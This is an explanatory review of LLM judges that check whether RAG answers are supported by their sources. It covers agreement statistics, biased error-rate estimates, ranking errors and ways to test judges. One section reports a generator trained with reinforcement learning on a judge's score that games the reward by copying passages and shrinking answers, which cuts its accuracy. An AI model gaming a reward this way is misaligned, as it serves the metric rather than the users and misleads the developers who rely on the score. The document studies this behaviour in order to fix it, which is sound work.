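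Deletion would probably rank first in any such comparison, since an empty answer contains no unsupported claims. Nobody measured whether the repaired answers were still useful. An evaluation can avoid rewarding systems for not answering by giving non-answers a low score. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) evaluated a Danish encyclopedia's RAG system and gave the lowest possible score to every question for which the search found no documents and the system declined to answer.

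### Why 90% agreement can mean very little

A developer might compare a judge's verdicts with people's before relying on it. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-4o-mini in *ragR*, a software package for building and evaluating RAG systems. They asked 30 questions about each of three documents: an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. GPT-4o-mini split the answers into 383 statements and judged whether the retrieved passages supported each one. Two people then judged the same statements.

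GPT-4o-mini agreed with the people on 90% to 93% of the statements. Nearly all the statements were supported, so a lenient judge would score high on raw agreement, as it would on plain accuracy, even if it missed many of the unsupported ones.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e, if both raters kept their own overall proportions but assigned their labels at random:

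κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose a person and a judge each flag 5 of 100 statements, but not the same ones. They disagree on 10 statements, so they agree on 90%. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is:

κ = (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

The judge found none of the errors, so kappa is near zero even though agreement is 90%. If three of its five flags had matched actual errors, agreement would have risen only to 96%, but kappa would have risen to 0.58.

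The table shows the results for the support of statements, the metric that *ragR* calls faithfulness.

| Document | Statements | Judge and people: agreement | Judge and people: kappa | Two people: agreement | Two people: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 131 | 90.1% | 0.257 | 95.4% | 0.604 |
| Policy brief | 175 | 93.1% | −0.010 | 95.4% | 0.615 |
| *Alice* | 77 | 90.3% | 0.303 | 96.1% | 0.749 |

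The policy brief is the clearest case. Counts worked out from the published figures are consistent with the judge, GPT-4o-mini, flagging about one of the 175 statements, and the two people flagging about eleven each on average, but not the one the judge flagged. GPT-4o-mini therefore seems to have passed almost everything and still scored 93%.

Rehman and colleagues interpret the results more favourably. They point out that kappa can be low even when two raters agree on nearly every item, because kappa then depends on a handful of cases. They also report Gwet's AC1, another coefficient, which was 0.885 to 0.926 for the same comparisons. But AC1 stays high when one label dominates. In the example above, AC1 would be 0.89 for the judge that found none of the five errors. The two people faced the same imbalance and still reached kappas of 0.60 to 0.75, so imbalance alone doesn't explain the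 judge's low values.

Each kappa is imprecise because few statements were unsupported. Kappa was low only for faithfulness. When the judge decided whether each retrieved passage was useful, both labels were common, and kappa was much higher (0.59 to 0.72) even though agreement was lower (81% to 88%).

### Estimating a system's error rate

A developer can also add up a judge's verdicts to estimate how often a system makes unsupported claims. The estimate includes the judge's false alarms and leaves out its misses:

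estimated error rate = r·p + f·(1 − p)

The shop's judge has a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. When 20% of claims are unsupported, it flags 22%, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. It overestimates the problem in a good system, flagging 13% of claims when 5% are unsupported, and underestimates it in a bad one, flagging 34% when 40% are unsupported. If the shop cut the true share of unsupported claims from 20% to 5%, the judge's estimate would fall by 9 points instead of 15.

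Collecting more answers makes such an estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Correcting it requires some human labels.

Godbole and Jia measured this bias for five judges. On summaries of media interviews, all five had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%. Yet GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck underestimated the error rate of every system, while the two smaller MiniCheck models overestimated it. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates were off by up to 12.9 points for single claims and up to 29.8 points for whole summaries, which count as unsupported if any claim in them is.

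The size of the bias also varied by task. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck's estimates were off by an average of 3 points on RAGTruth's news summaries and 14.4 points on its answers to questions, where the worst error was 22.3 points. An error that large would hide most real differences between good RAG systems when comparing a new estimate with an old human-labelled figure.

### Ranking systems

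A biased judge can still rank systems correctly. If its recall and false-alarm rate are the same for every system, and its recall is the higher of the two, a system with more unsupported claims will always get a higher estimate.

The trouble starts when the judge's error rates differ between systems. Imagine that the shop is choosing between a generator that mostly copies the help pages and one that rewrites them in plain English. The judge raises more false alarms on the rewritten answers and misses more fabrications in the copied ones:

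| Generator | True error rate | Judge's recall | Judge's false-alarm rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly copies | 6% | 50% | 3% | 5.8% |
| Mostly rewrites | 4% | 80% | 15% | 17.6% |

The shop would choose the copying generator, although it makes more errors. These numbers are invented, but the differences between the two rows are smaller than those Godbole and Jia found between copied and reworded news summaries. In a milder case of unequal treatment in their data, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged the room for improvement on another set of news summaries by 7.3 points for small generators and 0.8 points for large ones.

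Godbole and Jia also checked rankings directly, on eight datasets with answers from six systems each. They counted a pair of systems as wrongly ordered if the judge's labels showed a statistically significant difference and the human labels did not, or the reverse. GPT-4 Turbo got 26% of pairs wrong on average, and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck got 20% wrong.

These errors are less serious than the percentages suggest, because when the human labels showed that one system was significantly better, no judge found the other significantly better. The judges either found significant differences that were absent from the human labels or missed ones that were present, and most of the systems were too similar for the human labels to separate. This is consistent with the 2025 TREC results, in which GPT-OSS 120B ranked systems fairly well but scored them too high. A judge is more reliable at detecting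 large differences between systems than small ones, especially if one system paraphrases more.

### Training a generator on the verdicts

If a developer uses a judge's score to train the generator, the generator can learn to raise the score in ways the developer didn't want. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write answers that earn a high reward. The reward was the share of sentences that the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck judged supported, and it did not measure word overlap.

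The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion parameters) on ASQA, a dataset of questions that need long answers. Copying is the share of an answer's words that belong to runs of five or more words found verbatim in the passages. Accuracy is exact match, which measures whether the expected short answers appear in the text.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences judged supported | 87.1% | 98.9% |
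| Copying | 38.8% | 72.8% |
| Average length | 74 words | 14 words |
| Accuracy | 45.5% | 27.6% |

The model came to score almost perfectly on the measure used in training, but it copied nearly twice as much and left out much of what the user had asked for. The shorter answers probably explain much of the fall in accuracy, since 14 words leave little room for several expected answers.

Models that copy more probably score higher mainly because copied sentences are more often supported, rather than because of a judge's bias toward copied text. According to RAGTruth's human labels, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote in their own words were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the sentences they copied, so even a perfect judge would give a higher average score to a model that copied more. This explanation also fits the earlier finding that paraphrasing a summary barely changed the 7-billion-parameter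 MiniCheck's average score. A judge that rejected correct paraphrases would add to the incentive to copy.

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) regard copying as a benefit. They found that RAGTruth answers with more copied text had fewer unsupported claims, and they propose putting fragments of the source directly into answers. An exact quotation may well be the best answer to a question about a returns deadline, but it is less suitable when a customer needs several passages combined or a legal condition explained. Pham and colleagues accept that ordinary support rewards are adequate where users want quotations.

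Simple penalties did not solve the problem. When Pham and colleagues penalised copying, the share of copied words fell to 11.8%, but the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions and accuracy fell to 20.2%. When they penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, copying stayed about the same, refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7%, and the answers became shorter.

A reward that gives credit to a sentence only if the passages support it, the model did not copy it, and it says more than the question already did worked better. The method also scores each sentence separately, so a copied sentence gets no credit for being in a good answer. Across four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and five datasets, the error rate of sentences in the model's own words fell by 38% at the median, according to a judge not used in training. The number of such sentences that were supported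 rose by 46%. Accuracy on ASQA stayed within a point of its original level.

Human annotators confirmed the improvement on one dataset, where the share of one model's sentences they found unsupported fell from 33.2% before training to 24.8% after. But the trained models also declined to answer less often when the passages did not contain the answer, which would be a serious fault in a shop's assistant. Since MiniCheck still judged which sentences were supported, its false alarms on paraphrases would still discourage the model from paraphrasing.

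Another option is to reward answers for coverage as well as support. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a study of customer-support agents, combined the two, measuring coverage against verified claims from human operators' replies. It reports that the final agent had the lowest rate of unsupported content among the versions compared, at 8.6% of its text answers. That agent also gave a text answer most often, in 88.9% of cases, so its low error rate did not come from withholding answers.

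## Reducing dependence on wording and testing a judge before use

A developer whose judge rejects paraphrases can retrain it, change its prompt, change what it reads, or have a second judge recheck some of its verdicts. Researchers have tested most of these remedies, but the tests below measured overall accuracy or errors in ordinary answers, and none measured false alarms on paraphrases separately. A remedy could therefore raise a judge's average score without making it better at handling paraphrases.

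### Training on rewrites and small corruptions

If a judge relies on shared words, the obvious treatment is training data in which shared words don't predict the label. For the shop's returns policy, that would take four versions of the claim:

| | Close to the source's wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | Returns are accepted within 30 days of delivery if the product is unused. | You can send an item back up to 30 days after it arrives, provided you have not used it. |
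| **Unsupported** | Returns are accepted within 30 days of purchase if the item is unused. | You can send an item back up to 30 days after you buy it, provided you have not used it. |

The model needs to see all four, because one that saw only the correct paraphrase and the "purchase" sentence could learn the opposite mistake of treating copied wording as a sign of an error.

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies*, trained a very small judge, Qwen3-0.6B (600 million parameters), on data that included facts a language model had slightly altered so that they no longer matched their documents. A teacher model with 30 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning and verdict on each. The small model first learned to imitate the teacher. It then trained on cases that it had got wrong and the teacher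 had got right, which made it more likely to produce the teacher's response and less likely to produce its original response.

Its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact rose from 56.3% to 71.3% after the first stage and 73.6% after the second, compared with 76.3% for the teacher. Some of the training examples came from the benchmark's development data. Without them, accuracy after the first stage was only 62.1%, so a shop would probably need examples from its own help pages to get a similar gain. The study also didn't include a version trained without the altered facts, so their contribution is unknown.

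Evidence on training with paraphrased supported claims seems to be missing. The *MiniCheck* method comes closest, because a language model paraphrased the supporting sentences when it wrote the training documents. That may be why paraphrase hardly affected the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, but testing this would require training a second model on documents that kept the original wording.

### Training on claims that need several documents

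Seo and colleagues built training data for claims whose evidence is spread over several documents. Starting from a Wikipedia page, a language model extracted a fact, asked a question about it, and answered the question from another page. For example, it took the fact that computers can execute programs from the page on computers, asked what a program is, and found the answer on the page about programs. After several rounds, it combined the facts into one claim. Seo and colleagues made unsupported examples by removing some of the documents or changing a detail in the claim.

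The researchers trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters) on 57,000 examples from the entailment dataset ANLI, and a second on the same examples plus 25,200 of the new ones. The table gives macro F1, the mean of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

| Test claims | ANLI only | With multi-document examples |
|---|---|---|
| CoverBench (complex sources such as financial tables) | 58.5 | 66.0 |
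| Hover (claims that combine several Wikipedia pages) | 75.6 | 81.0 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| LLM-AggreFact datasets | 80.8 | 81.1 |

The gains were large on claims that needed several steps of reasoning, but close to zero on the datasets most like ordinary RAG answers. This training might help the judge assess the claim that verified new users can request seven extra days, if the program gives it both passages at once.

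The test is less informative about fabrications that copy the source's wording, because the researchers first removed claims that closely matched the source text, which they considered too easy. Such a filter could well remove the "purchase" sentence, which is hard to judge because it matches so closely.

Preparing the judge takes the most computation, since a model with 405 billion parameters generated the examples. The trained judge can give a verdict directly or reason in writing first. Its scores were about the same either way, but written reasoning makes errors easier to trace.

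### Giving the judge a reading strategy

A prompt costs much less to change than a model. Ye and colleagues based theirs on how students answer true-or-false questions about a text. One prompt splits a claim into separate facts, and another has the judge check each fact in four steps:

1. Does the document mention the things that the fact is about?
2. Does it explicitly support how the fact describes them?
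3. Does it explicitly support the relation between them?
4. Can the judge infer anything it has not yet verified?

This order could help with paraphrases because if the document doesn't state a relation explicitly, the judge goes on to step 4 instead of rejecting the fact. In the paper's example, a document says that ice can change into water and water into vapour, "and vice versa", and the claim is that vapour can change into ice. Likewise, the shop's passage never says that an item "arrives", but a judge can infer this from "delivery", though it can't infer the date of purchase.

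The table shows balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact for two models without extra training.

| Prompt | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting and all four steps | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| All four steps, no splitting | 74.6% | 76.0% |
| Splitting, no steps | 73.1% | 75.9% |
| Neither | 72.1% | 74.7% |
| Splitting and steps 1 to 3, no inference allowed | 73.4% | 75.9% |
| Splitting and step 4 only | 74.5% | 73.2% |

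The full method raised the small model's score by 3.5 points and the larger model's by 1.6. Forbidding inference lowered the small model's score by 2.2 points. More false alarms on reworded claims could explain that drop, but the paper doesn't report false alarms and misses separately.

The strategy also used less computation than free reasoning. Qwen3-4B used about 2,100 tokens with it, while the version that reasons at length before answering used about 17,000 and scored lower (73.1%). Even 2,100 tokens is far too many for an application that must return a verdict in a few hundred milliseconds.

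Ye and colleagues had two chatbots reword the four steps, and the small model's score changed by no more than 0.2 points. This tested the effect of rewording the prompt, not the claims. When they read the judge's mistakes, they found it was sometimes too strict. In one case, it identified support for a fact in the document, then rejected the fact because of a slight difference in wording. The prompt therefore doesn't eliminate these errors, although written reasoning makes them visible.

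Another easy option is to add worked examples to the prompt. Seo and colleagues added nine examples, and 11 of 12 general models improved. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 78.1 to 84.8 in macro F1, and OpenAI's o1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7. But only three of the nine examples were supported claims, and GPT-4o accepted far fewer ambiguous claims with this prompt than with a lenient one. A developer worried about false alarms should include some heavily reworded supported claims among the examples.

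### Changing what the judge reads

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested several changes to the judge's input. None of its language-model judges was small, so the sizes of the changes' effects may be different for small models.

Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, or about 14%. It also makes the prompt and output slightly longer. The judge may miss invented details, like the shop's free return postage, because they have no matching sentence to cite, so a developer who adopts this rule should check that the judge still flags them.

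Stating the requirements an answer had to meet had a much larger effect. In an experiment that varied four inputs separately, doing so removed 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer. Showing the judge the user's question reduced neither kind of error. A short, clear definition of "supported" is therefore worth including in the prompt.

Showing the judge only the 11% of the source closest to the claims kept 98% of its recall, but this mainly saves computation. Recall fell by only 2 to 5 points when the right source was mixed with ten irrelevant documents, so removing irrelevant text has a limited benefit. Picking sentences by shared words could even make the judge worse on paraphrased claims, because it may leave out the sentence that supports the claim.

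When the judge saw a correct, human-written summary beside the news article, the share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged as unsupported rose from 31% to 70%. According to the paper, the judge treated anything missing from the summary as unsupported, even if the article supported it. References did help with questions that have a single right answer. For longer answers, a shop that keeps reference answers to common questions should be cautious about showing them to its judge.

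### Sending some verdicts to a second judge

A program could accept a small judge's verdict when its score is near 0 or 1 and send the remaining claims to a larger judge or a person. At the prices Do Rosario and Atef reported, checking 1,000 claims with the cheap model and rechecking a tenth of them with the frontier model would cost about $0.94, compared with $8.93 for the frontier model alone.

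This plan would leave many errors unchecked because judges often give extreme scores when they are wrong. Of the 1,549 false alarms from the 32-billion-parameter verifier that Mulakkayala and colleagues tested, 1,098 had scores below 0.10. Rechecking only scores between 0.10 and the cut-off of 0.50 would reach the other 451, or 29%. Rechecking every flagged claim would reach all 1,549, but it would mean rechecking 37% of all claims and would not correct any misses.

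A larger judge may also repeat the error, as GPT-4 Turbo raised nearly as many false alarms on reworded news summaries as the small judges did. Human review is slow. People took about four minutes per claim in the audit by Seo and colleagues, so rechecking 100 claims would take most of a working day. A limited search found no study of how many wrongly rejected paraphrases either check would correct.

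### Setting the cut-off on local data

For a judge that returns a score, a developer can label a few hundred claims from the system's own answers and use them to choose a cut-off that suits the judge's purpose. To limit wrong deadlines, the shop could raise the cut-off until the judge misses no more than 10% of the unsupported claims in the sample, then check whether it flags too many supported ones.

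Godbole and Jia tested cut-offs for a different purpose, estimating how often a system makes unsupported claims. They used the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck and answers from RAGTruth's six generators. They chose a cut-off on one generator's labelled answers, applied it to the other five, and repeated this for each generator. They chose each cut-off either by matching the share of flagged claims to the share that people had labelled unsupported or by maximising balanced accuracy. The table shows how far, on average, the estimates were from the human-labelled rates, in percentage points.

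| Answers | Usual cut-off of 0.5 | Cut-off that matches the labelled rate | Cut-off with the best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Summaries of more recent news | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Choosing the cut-off to match the labelled rate improved the estimates for all four kinds of answer, while choosing it to maximise balanced accuracy made them worse for all four. Balanced accuracy gives each unsupported claim more weight when such claims are rare. In a sample with 20 unsupported and 980 supported claims, catching one more unsupported claim raises balanced accuracy as much as 49 false alarms lower it. The cut-off that maximises balanced accuracy can therefore flag far more claims than are unsupported.

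If the cut-off is set so that the judge's overall rate matches the labelled rate, the sample will contain as many false alarms as misses. These errors cancel out in the total, but the individual verdicts may still be poor.

No cut-off can fix a judge that ranks claims by wording. If the judge scores the fabricated "purchase" sentence above the correct paraphrase, any cut-off that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the fabrication.

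### Correcting an estimated error rate

If a judge returns only verdicts, a developer can correct the total instead. Rearranging the earlier formula for the share flagged, r·p + f·(1 − p), gives the true share of unsupported claims:

p = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

The shop's judge has a recall (r) of 70% and a false-alarm rate (f) of 10%, so the formula corrects a flagged share of 22% to (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.20, the true rate. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1.

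The formula needs a good estimate of recall, which requires labelling enough unsupported claims. Suppose the shop labelled answers from a very careful generator and found only five unsupported claims, of which the judge caught two. Estimated recall would be 40%, and the corrected estimate would be (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.40, double the true rate.

Godbole and Jia got much worse results on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries when they measured the judge's error rates on GPT-3.5's answers, in which only 0.8% of claims were unsupported. The corrected estimates for the other generators were off by an average of 65.6 points. When they used Llama 2 13B's answers instead, in which 9.6% of claims were unsupported, the average error was 1.8 points, about half the error without correction. They advise against calibrating on the system with the fewest errors.

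The correction didn't help on the recent news summaries, even with a better choice of generator. It assumes the judge has the same error rates for every system, which is doubtful if one system paraphrases more than another. Where the judge gives a score, matching the labelled rate is safer.

### Judges that score well and fail simple tests

*GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2025) provides 144 small tests for judges of RAG answers. They come in nine sets of 16, and each set uses one question with slightly different answers and passages. In one test the answer distorts a fact, and in another it cites the wrong passage. Another test catches judges that rely on their own knowledge, because the passages contain something absurd that the answer correctly repeats. A judge passes a test if its scores fall within the expected range.

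Agreement with GPT-4's scores is a common measure of a judge's quality, but it can miss large differences in test results. On 200 answers outside the tests, the correlation with GPT-4's scores for answer relevance was 0.60 for Prometheus 2 (7 billion parameters) and 0.62 for a Llama 3 model (8 billion) that the researchers had trained on about 1,000 of GPT-4's evaluations. Yet Prometheus 2 passed 52.8% of the tests and the trained Llama 3 passed 81.4%. Prometheus 2 was at a disadvantage because its developers had trained it to give scores from 1 to 5, and many of the tests require a yes or no.

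Training raised Llama 3's overall pass rate from 39.9% to 81.4%, but its pass rate on groundedness, which in GroUSE also requires correct citations, fell slightly, from 56.9% to 52.8%. GPT-4 reached 92.4% on groundedness. A team that chose the trained model for its overall score would therefore get a weak judge of whether answers are supported.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source program from the research organisation RAND that generates such tests automatically. It paraphrases a response, changes its layout, lengthens or shortens it, or rewrites it so that the correct verdict is reversed. It also submits the same response several times to check whether the verdict changes. The researchers tried it on four large judges, with tasks such as grading student essays and recognising harmful responses. None of the tasks involved judging groundedness,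 and most tests used only ten responses.

No judge was consistently reliable. On average, the judges gave the expected verdict on 58% to 72% of paraphrased responses, depending on the task. Paraphrasing did not cause all of these failures, since on the essays the judges averaged 60% on paraphrases but only 37.5% on essays the program resubmitted unchanged. A test of paraphrases therefore needs the original wording as a control.

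Layout changes such as extra blank lines also caused failures. They caused more than paraphrasing did on the essays and one set of harmful responses, but fewer on another set.

In a test on records of AI agents' actions, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both 81.3% accurate. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 violations and wrongly flagged 1 of 16 acceptable records, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 violations and wrongly flagged 4 acceptable records. With so few records the difference could be chance, but accuracy alone would not have shown it.

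### A paired test for paraphrases and fabrications

A developer can test both errors directly, without training anything:

1. Sample 200 supported claims from the system's real answers, preferably each from a different passage. Include some claims that need two passages.
2. For each claim, write one faithful paraphrase and one minimal fabrication. Vary the fabrications by changing a number in some, dropping a condition in others, and so on.
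3. Have two people label every paraphrase and fabrication against the passages, in random order and without knowing which is which. Rewrite or discard any that they disagree about.
4. Run the originals, paraphrases and fabrications through the whole checking program, including the splitter and the search, at the cut-off that the system will use.
5. Report the share of paraphrases flagged and the share of fabrications passed as two separate numbers.

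A language model can draft the rewrites, but people need to check them. When Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite summaries with equivalent negations, some rewrites reversed the original meaning. In the RAND study, reviewers accepted the rewrites for three benchmarks without changes but had to edit 14 of the 16 agent records that were supposed to contain a violation.

Labelling takes the most time. Two people reading 400 sentences each would need about 53 hours between them at four minutes per sentence. That rate comes from an audit that included long technical documents. At one minute per sentence, which seems plausible for short help pages, the total would be about 13 hours.

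Suppose the judge flags 24 of the 200 paraphrases, a false-alarm rate of 12%. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200) ≈ 0.045

The true rate is therefore probably between 7.5% and 16.5%, a margin of 4.5 points either way. With 50 paraphrases the margin would be about 9 points, and halving the 4.5-point margin would take 800 paraphrases. If the judge passes 50 of the 200 fabrications, its miss rate is 25%, give or take 6 points. The real margins are wider than these calculations give, because several claims from the same passage tend to produce the same error.

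A false-alarm rate of 12% on paraphrases doesn't mean that wording caused all the errors. The originals help to separate the causes:

| | Paraphrase passed | Paraphrase flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Original passed** | 170 | 20 |
| **Original flagged** | 6 | 4 |

The judge flagged 10 originals (5%) and 24 paraphrases (12%), so paraphrasing added 7 points. Only the 26 claims whose verdict changed affect that difference, and its margin is:

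1.96 × √(26 − (20 − 6)²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.049

The increase is probably real, but it could be as small as 2 points or as large as 12. If the originals already share few words with the passages, the test will understate the effect of wording. Godbole and Jia recommend sampling claims from across the range of word overlap, which would also show where false alarms are most common.

A judge that marked copied text as unsupported could do well on both the paraphrases and the fabrications, but it would also flag many originals that stay close to the passages. Adding a reworded fabrication to each set, such as "up to 30 days after you buy it", would show whether the judge catches the same error in different words.

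The developer should not choose the cut-off on the test claims, because the error rates would then look better than they are. If the originals are left out, half of the test items are fabrications, so a much larger share of flags will be correct than in real use. The developer can predict the share in real use with the precision formula, using the miss rate, the false-alarm rate for ordinary answers, and the share of unsupported claims in the system's real answers.
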